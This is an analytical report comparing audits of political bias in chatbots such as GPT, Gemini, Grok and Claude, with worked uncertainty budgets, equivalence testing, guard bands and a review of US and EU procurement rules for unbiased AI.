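Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals, such as "an aviation tax should be introduced", from three online voter guides and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media captions. Each combination had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This gave 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in all. The team sent every prompt once, in Swedish and at temperature 0. About 1 percent of the answers were empty, most of them from DeepSeek.

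Gemini 2.5 Flash then put each text into one of six classes: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or balanced, mostly against, only against, or refusal. To calculate a model's position on a proposal, the team scored the first five classes from +2 to −2, left out refusals and averaged over the writing tasks. On the proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position is therefore

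(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The paper gives no uncertainty for these positions, but the counts are enough to estimate one. The 74 scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, so the standard error is 1.3/√74, or 0.15, and the expanded uncertainty is 0.3. This covers the scatter between writing tasks but not the grader's errors. The researchers have set aside 540 texts for two people to classify as a check on the grader, but that work is not yet complete.

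The table shows how the models responded to the neutral prompts. The first two columns count the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into the class named in the column heading. The last two compare each model's 107 positions with those of the other five models.

| Model | Neutral or balanced | Only in favour | Average correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
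| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal, although the proposals come from both left and right. The prompts may explain much of this, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites supporting arguments.

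Grok differed noticeably from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, its position was +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. On life sentences for teenagers, its position was +1.07 and the others averaged +0.36. These gaps alone are weak evidence of a conservative slant, because Grok wrote one-sidedly supportive texts more often than any other model, and conservatives tend to support both proposals.

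Two proposals about gender are better evidence because they point in opposite directions. The other models supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and strongly supported the second (+1.92). A general tendency to agree with proposals would have raised both of Grok's scores and left its correlation with the other models high, but that correlation is the lowest in the table.

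The team also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose voter-guide answers are scored −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, with average differences between 1.45 and 1.52, although Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

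Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presented the finding as a claim about where the models stand. The party distances are poor evidence for that claim. A model that wrote only neutral texts would have a position of 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 where the party answered mildly and 2 where it answered strongly. The closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whichever side they took. GPT, which wrote neutral texts on most issues, is fairly close to this case.

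### Two quizzes and a daily score

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports an autumn 2025 test of seven chatbots using the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. The researchers asked every question three times in new chat windows, repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot declined, and kept the most frequent answer. Gemini consistently refused to answer. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", which is on the left.

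Brookings states no uncertainty and acknowledges that reducing three runs to one answer hides inconsistency. If a model agrees with a statement 60 percent of the time and otherwise disagrees, "agree" will be the majority answer in three runs only 65 percent of the time, so a second test could easily record the opposite answer. The conservative chatbot Arya was inconsistent on 42.5 percent of the questions.

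Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives chatbots the Political Compass test every day with the same prompt, and publishes daily scores and a moving average. Daily testing is a good way to estimate run-to-run scatter and to notice when a hosted model changes, but with a fixed prompt it can't measure the effect of wording. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, Lott uses its most recent earlier answer, so a score can combine answers from before and after an update.

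### The audits side by side

Two other audits each cover GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, the three model families that appear most often. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the software company Promptfoo, asked four models to agree or disagree with 2,500 statements and had another model grade the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had three models grade the replies from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal).

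| Audit and date | Measurand | Items and rater | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, 2025 | Average lean, 0.5 is the centre | 2,500 statements; language model | 4.1: 0.745 | 2.5 Pro: 0.718 | 4: 0.655 | ±0.28 to ±0.41 |
| Free Systems, late summer 2025 | Slant that Americans perceive | Contested questions; public | Left | Closest to neutral | Furthest left | None in the text |
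| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Place on two quizzes | 62 and 16 questions; quiz keys | Left | Refused | Moved right on one, left on the other | None |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Even-handed pairs | 1,350 pairs; Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5: 89% | 2.5 Pro: 97% | 4: 96% | Sampling interval |
| Sakhawat and colleagues, 2026 | Political Compass, economic | 62 statements; quiz key | – | 2.5 Flash: −6.3 | 4.1 Fast: +3.0 | Spread over ten prompt openings |
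| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Values in role play | 20 scenarios; three models | +29.1 | +28.4 | −7.8 | Standard deviations of 8 to 31 |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 30 questions; reporter | 5.5: 80% | 3.1 Pro: 7% | 4.3: 40% | None; five repeats as a check |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July–August 2026 | Proposals with mostly neutral texts | 107 proposals, 77 tasks; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat Latest: 77 | 2.5 Pro: 43 | 4.3: 9 | None for positions |
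| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, 2026 | Political Compass, economic, in English | 62 statements; quiz key | 5.2: −5.7 | – | – | Spread over four runs |
| Lott, daily | Political Compass | 62 statements; quiz key | Changes daily | Changes daily | Changes daily | Moving average |

The last column mixes quantities that are not comparable. In Promptfoo's "0.745 ± 0.28" for GPT-4.1, the ±0.28 appears to be the standard deviation of the individual grades. Dividing it by √2500 gives a standard error of only 0.006, which would not cast doubt on the model's left lean. The choice of grader matters more, since the average score over all answers ranged from 0.658 to 0.718 across four graders. That range is wider than the 0.009 gap between Grok and Claude Opus 4, the two models closest to the centre.

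### Two measurements of Claude

The normalised error applies only to results with the same measurand, and hardly any of the audits in the table share one. The clearest exception is The Washington Post's test and its replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. Both used the same questions and system prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3 percent of its answers in the Post's test and 38.0 percent in the replication.

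Because both used the same 30 questions, part of their error is identical. The two results can be written as

x₁ = t + q + r₁

x₂ = t + q + r₂

Here t is the share that a very large set of similar questions would give, q is the error from using these particular 30, and r₁ and r₂ are the errors from random variation in the answers. The difference is

x₁ − x₂ = r₁ − r₂

so both t and q drop out. If the 30 questions happen to provoke one-sided answers, they do so in both tests.

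The Post's reporter scored one answer per question, while the replication appears to have used five. At a share of about 40 percent, a single answer has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose three-quarters of this variance comes from differences between questions and a quarter from variation in Claude's answers to the same question. The standard uncertainties are then as follows.

| Source | The Post | Replication |
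|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Random variation in answers | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| **Combined** | **8.9** | **8.0** |

Someone who overlooked the shared term would calculate a normalised error of

5.3 / (2 × √(8.9² + 8.0²)) = 0.22

Without it, the result is

5.3 / (2 × √(4.5² + 2.0²)) = 0.54

The two audits agree under both tests, though the second is more than twice as strict. The three-to-one split is an assumption, but the conclusion depends little on it, because the normalised error stays below 1 as long as random variation accounts for at least 7 percent of the variance.

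This agreement is good evidence that two people can reproduce the Post's procedure, at least for Claude, but it is no evidence that the 30 questions are typical or that the prompt is sensible. To generalise from 43.3 percent to other political questions, a reader has to add the 7.7 points back to the uncertainty budget.

### GPT: mostly test conditions

The Post and the Swedish team tested different model versions in different languages and measured different quantities, but their results, 80 percent and neutral texts, probably conflict mainly because of test conditions. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish team allowed about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words. Removing the Post's system prompt alone lowered GPT-5.5's share from 80 to 34 percent in the replication.

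The scoring rules make the contrast harder to explain. The Post's test counts a text that strongly favours one side but mentions an objection as presenting both sides. The Swedish study would count the same text as "mostly in favour", so GPT had to meet a stricter standard there to be called neutral.

Test conditions can also push GPT toward taking sides. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 mostly geopolitical issues, and GPT-5 took a side on every one. Some prompts named two countries in brackets and asked which was justified, which leaves little room for a balanced answer.

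GPT's rank also varies. It was furthest left in the tests by the Post and Promptfoo, but third of eight in *PoliticsBench*, behind Llama and DeepSeek. The 8.2-point gap between GPT and DeepSeek may be due to chance, because with 20 scenarios their scores have standard errors of 1.8 and 5.7 points respectively. In the three-language study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was the furthest left of five models on economic issues in French, but Qwen was further left in English.

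### Gemini: mostly the measurand

Gemini looks almost neutral in the Post's audit, Anthropic's audit and the ratings by members of the public, but clearly left-wing in *PoliticsBench*, Promptfoo's test and the Political Compass. The first three measured how Gemini treats a dispute when it is free to describe both sides, while the other three made it take a position. These results do not conflict, because a model can explain both sides fairly and still lean left when it has to choose.

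Part of the lean measured in *PoliticsBench* may come from the scale's zero point. Khetan and Khetan gave their graders a deliberately balanced answer, and it scored +15.5 on average. If the same offset applies to every scenario, Gemini's +28.4 falls to about +13, which is still well above its standard error of 3.5. However, one balanced answer is weak evidence for this correction.

Refusals are harder to compare across audits. Gemini declined to answer both of Brookings' quizzes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly all of Promptfoo's 2,500 statements. Different test conditions probably explain this. Brookings used the free chat app and asked for Gemini's "preferences", while Promptfoo used the API and told the model not to hedge or claim neutrality. Nobody seems to have varied these conditions one at a time, and the Gemini versions may also have differed.

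Google's failure to reproduce the few one-sided answers that the Post got from Gemini remains unexplained.

### Grok: several causes at once

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used Grok as one of its graders, describes the evidence on Grok's politics as mixed.

| Apparent contradiction | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Grok moved right on the Political Compass but was on the left in Pew's quiz | Measurand: the two quizzes ask different questions |
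| Grok 3 and Grok 4 leaned left on questionnaires, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 | Version |
| Grok 4.3 gave mainly left-leaning arguments in the Post's test but took conservative positions in Sweden | Measurand and test conditions |
| The public rated Grok furthest left, while a model placed it closer to the centre than GPT or Gemini | Unexplained; possibly the rater |

There is good independent evidence that the model version affects measured bias. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how the New York Times put the same questions to successive versions of Grok in 2025. By July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. A single left–right score would have averaged these shifts together. Timoneda's comparison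 of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion likewise found a change that did not show in the average score.

The two audits in the third row tested the same version of Grok within about two months of each other. In the Post's test, Grok presented only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. The clearest Swedish finding compares Grok with the other models. The two audits agree on that comparison, because Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test.

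The fourth row is the most puzzling because both audits date from around the same summer. Hall and his colleagues found that models often judge slant differently from the public, so the choice of rater could explain the disagreement. But the tasks also differed. People rated answers to contested questions, while Promptfoo's grader scored single sentences in which Grok had to take a side. Having the public rate Promptfoo's sentences would separate the two explanations.

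*PoliticsBench* gives Grok a score of −7.8, to the right of centre, with a standard error of 6.9. The 95 percent interval runs from −22 to +7, so the result is compatible with a slight lean either way. Subtracting the 15.5-point offset would move the whole interval to the right of centre, so whether this audit contradicts those that place Grok on the left depends on which score it treats as the centre.

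### What holds across audits

A left-of-centre lean on questionnaires is the most consistent finding. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found it on the economic axis for all five of their models in all three languages. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* found it on four tests, with Grok 3 closest to the centre on average. Two exceptions are Grok 4.1 Fast and Arya, which its developer designed to be conservative.

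These audits are not fully independent. Several use the Political Compass, Brookings copied its prompt wording from Rozado, and Lott built Tracking AI after seeing Rozado's work. An error in the Political Compass would affect the scores of every audit that uses it, but the test's zero would have to be misplaced by 5.7 points on a 20-point scale to remove GPT-5.2's lean. Promptfoo's 2,500 statements and the Pew survey questions that Törnberg and Schimmel used don't depend on the Political Compass, and they also produced left-of-centre results.

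Model rankings are much less stable. Different audits have placed Grok furthest left, near the middle and furthest right. GPT was the most one-sided model in the Post's test but the most neutral in the Swedish study. Sampling error can't explain reversals this large.

The audits agree even less about how large the lean is in ordinary use, as GPT-5.5's results with and without the Post's system prompt show. None of the audits in the table drew its prompts from a representative sample of political conversations, so none can measure the size of the lean in ordinary use, even if its error bar is small.

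## What should a bias report state, and how should decisions use it?

Many disagreements between published audits would have been easier to resolve if each report had stated its measurand, test conditions and uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that AI evaluations in general report at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. A bias report can start from this list, but it also needs a convention for zero, an uncertainty budget and a list of known effects that the budget leaves out.

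### A report, filled in

The entries below are for an invented audit of an invented model.

| Entry | Hypothetical audit |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Average helpfulness of answers to left-wing requests minus that of answers to right-wing requests, on a scale from 0 to 100, for contested US policy topics |
| Zero | Equal help for both sides; a positive score means more help for the left |
| Model and settings | Model M, version of 1 October 2026, through the API; temperature 1; no system prompt, web search or length limit |
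| Asker | Unidentified, writing in English |
| Items | 200 pairs of requests, one pair per topic, from the two main parties' platforms |
| Prompt sample | Ten wordings of the request, each used with every pair |
| Raters | Two models from different developers; two people check 200 answers |
| Result | +3.0 ± 3.2 points (coverage factor 2, about 95 percent) |
| Known effects left out | Other languages, askers who reveal their politics, later versions of the model, mistakes that both graders share |
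| Interests | The developer paid for the audit; the auditor published the plan beforehand |

The ±3.2 comes from a budget with four rows.

| Source | What the auditor knows | Type | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics and random variation in answers | Differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 14 points; 200 pairs | A | 14/√200 = 0.99 |
| Wording of the request | Scores for the ten wordings have a standard deviation of 2.2 points beyond random variation | A | 2.2/√10 = 0.70 |
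| Grader | The two graders' scores are 2 points apart; the report uses the midpoint | B | 1.0/√3 = 0.58 |
| Unequal pairs | Leaving out pairs that a politically mixed panel found lopsided moves the score by up to 1.5 points | B | 1.5/√3 = 0.87 |
| **Combined** | | | **1.6** |

With only the usual error bar, the auditor would have reported +3.0 ± 2.0.

The report should also include the results for each topic, because opposite slants on different topics cancel in the average.

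### What it costs

A minimal version could use the same 200 pairs but give the model each pair only once, with 20 pairs in each of the ten wordings. A second grader would check a quarter of the answers. The full version gives the model every pair in all ten wordings, and both graders score every answer. It also repeats the requests once with an openly progressive asker and once with an openly conservative one, to give a profile of scores instead of a single number.

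| Model calls | Minimal | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 4,000 |
| First grader | 400 | 4,000 |
| Second grader | 100 | 4,000 |
| Two stated askers, answers and grades | – | 2,400 |
| **Total** | **900** | **14,400** |

At an assumed price of two cents per call, the minimal version costs $18 and the full version $288. Paying people to grade answers will probably cost more. If two people each grade 200 answers at three minutes per answer, the grading will take 20 hours in total.

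The minimal version saves money but leaves a larger uncertainty. With one answer per request, the differences within pairs might have a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 14. If less thorough checks also double the limits for the graders and for unequal pairs, the expanded uncertainty is

2 × √(1.41² + 0.70² + 1.15² + 1.73²) = 5.2 points

This is good enough to detect a slant of 15 points. But the auditor could not use it to show that a model's slant is below 5 points, even if the score was exactly zero.

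### Failing to find bias

Suppose a buyer accepts a slant of up to 5 points in either direction and receives the result +3.0 ± 3.2. The interval, from −0.2 to 6.2, includes zero, so the developer could announce that the audit found no statistically significant bias. But the interval also includes a slant of 6 points, which is above the buyer's limit, so the audit hasn't shown that the model is neutral. Similarly, in the Swedish study, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, but this doesn't show that the models were equally close to all of them.

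A rule that passes any model without a significant bias also rewards poor measurement. If the auditor had used 20 pairs instead of 200, the expanded uncertainty would have been 6.7 points. A model that scored +6.0 would then have passed, even though the best estimate of its slant was above the buyer's limit.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor initially assumes that the slant is unacceptable, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies inside a band that the buyer set in advance. Drug regulators test generic medicines this way. In the standard test, the body's exposure to the generic is divided by its exposure to the original, and the 90 percent interval for that ratio must lie between 80 and 125 percent.

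The table applies three rules to three invented results, with a band of ±5 points.

| Result | Interval | Interval includes zero | Score is inside the band | Whole interval is inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 ± 3.2 | −0.2 to 6.2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| +6.0 ± 6.7 | −0.7 to 12.7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| +2.5 ± 1.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model in the last row almost certainly has a slant, but one that is almost certainly small enough for this buyer. The model fails the first rule only because the auditor measured the slant so precisely.

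Statisticians usually test for equivalence with a 90 percent interval, because this amounts to two one-sided tests at 5 percent each. For the audit in the template, that interval is +3.0 ± 2.6. Its upper end is 5.6, so the model still fails.

The buyer has to choose the band, and no statistical method can supply it. One possible guide is how much the score changes when the auditor rewords requests in ways that shouldn't matter, since a slant smaller than that would be hard to notice in use. Another is the smallest difference in help that readers from both parties can detect. The buyer should choose the band before seeing any scores, and a developer should not choose it for its own model.

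### Guard bands

Metrologists reach similar decisions by moving the pass mark. JCGM's guidance on conformity assessment, JCGM 106, distinguishes the limits that an object has to meet from the limits that a laboratory applies to its measurements. The gap between them is a guard band. A common choice is to make it as wide as the expanded uncertainty, which for the hypothetical audit gives

5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8 points

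The model therefore passes only if its score is between −1.8 and +1.8. At +1.8, the chance that the true slant exceeds 5 points is about 2 percent, assuming a bell-shaped distribution and no other information about the model. Without a guard band, the model would pass with its score of +3.0, and the chance of an excessive slant would be about 11 percent. For a score just under 5, that chance would be almost 50 percent.

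This guard band protects the buyer. To protect the vendor, the buyer can put the guard band on the other side of the limit and reject a model only if its score is beyond 5.0 + 3.2 = 8.2 points. The auditor then needs more data before calling a score between 1.8 and 8.2 either "within the limit" or "over the limit". A developer who wants to advertise a model as even-handed should have to meet the limit of 1.8. An agency that wants to cancel a contract should have to show a score beyond 8.2, because a mistaken cancellation would be costly for the vendor.

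### What US agencies ask for

The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A bias score measures outputs, so even a perfect score could not establish what a developer intended.

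The order allows vendors to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It also told the Office of Management and Budget to avoid over-prescription, which may be why the resulting guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), has no pass mark. The guidance requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report problems, and a model, system or data card. In an optional second tier, agencies that want more assurance can also ask for the results and method of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts.

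Neither document asks for the uncertainty of a bias result. A vendor can meet the optional tier's request by submitting "94 percent even-handed" along with the method. The consequences can still be serious, because the Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

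Agencies have since turned this guidance into purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon told its purchasing staff that compliance was mandatory and gave them templates for solicitations and contracts. Staff can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

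The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, took a different approach the same month. Its new clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

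Two of the GSA's other terms depend directly on measurement. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Will mentions no threshold or margin of error for these tests. An earlier draft, from June, let the government run tests without disclosing its benchmarks and methods to the contractor in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training a model to pass, but a vendor who knows neither the measurand nor the uncertainty budget can't tell whether a bad score is due to measurement error. The government could keep most questions secret and still publish the measurand's definition, the uncertainty budget and a sample of the questions.

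The second term requires contractors to report, within seven calendar days, any change that "materially increases" output bias. Shared errors largely cancel when an auditor compares two versions with the same instrument. But if the expanded uncertainty of the change is still 2 points, a contractor can't reliably detect an increase of 1 point. The parties need to agree on how large an increase counts as material, and the contractor's test has to be precise enough to detect it.

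The EU has no specific test or limit for a chatbot's political bias. The nearest provision is in the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, though that chapter concerns severe risks such as help with weapons. NAAIMES notes that evaluations under the chapter must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility would be hard to demonstrate without some estimate of the spread between results.

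### Official advice on statistics

Official advice on evaluating AI recommends reporting uncertainty, but it is voluntary and mostly about capabilities. In January 2026, NIST, the US national measurement institute, published a draft on benchmark tests called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of its stated purposes is to inform procurement. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and keeping claims within a test's intended scope. It also cautions that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective tasks, which would include much of the grading in a bias audit.

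A second, more technical NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals based on the usual formula, the standard deviation divided by √n, are valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed list. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

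Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, the language models averaged about 83 percent. According to NIST's summary of the report, they answered each question more consistently on the table-reading task, but their scores varied more between questions. An auditor who finds this pattern should add questions, while one who finds inconsistent answers to the same question should add repeats. These two components make up only the first row of the hypothetical budget.

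The international guidance is similar. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per item and check model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The Canadian department asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent interval from 74 to 89 percent. That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The department separately asks evaluators to disclose possible systematic errors, such as those of a model grader.

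Official methods for combining such errors with sampling uncertainty are less developed. In its report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems, NIST said it was still developing methods to capture and propagate measurement uncertainty.

### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection. NAAIMES leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. But many audits already collect enough answers. The Swedish team, for example, collected about five times as many answers per model as the full version above requires. Spreading the existing prompts over several wordings adds no calls, as in the minimal version. Human checks are the main expense, and a small research group may not have 20 hours of graders' time. An auditor who can't afford these checks can still publish a budget with a larger entry for the grader.

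A budget can make guesses look more precise than they are. In the budget for GPT-5.5's 80 percent, the combined uncertainty ranged from 7 to 33 points depending on what the auditor assumed about test conditions. Rounding the figures doesn't solve this problem, but publishing the rows lets readers substitute their own assumptions. Leaving out a row amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero, which is no more cautious than including a guess.

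An auditor who wants a model to pass can also manipulate the Type B entries. Exaggerating the uncertainty helps if a model passes whenever its interval includes zero, while understating it helps under equivalence testing. For example, if the hypothetical model had scored +2.0, its interval would reach 5.2 and it would fail the equivalence test. Without the two Type B rows, the expanded uncertainty would be 2.4 points, so the interval would end at 4.4 and the model would pass. At its actual score of +3.0, the model would fail even without those rows.

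The buyer can limit this by requiring the auditor to give evidence for each entry and to fix the estimation method before the test. The buyer could also set minimum uncertainties for the grader and the pairing, which an auditor could lower only with new data. A comparison between laboratories would expose uncertainties that are consistently too small. Auditors could still manipulate Type B estimates, but a published entry of ±1.0 for the grader is easier to challenge than a missing one.

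Many readers ignore intervals. Chalmers' headline about the "political middle-ground" had no room for one, and the Post's 80 percent figure circulated without one. A guard band helps because it builds the uncertainty into the pass mark. A purchasing officer who knows that the limit for this audit is 1.8 points can see that +3.0 is too high without knowing what a coverage factor is. But each audit's limit has to come from its own budget. If the officer applied the 1.8-point limit to the minimal version, whose uncertainty is 5.2 points, a score of +1.5 would pass even though its interval extends to +6.7.
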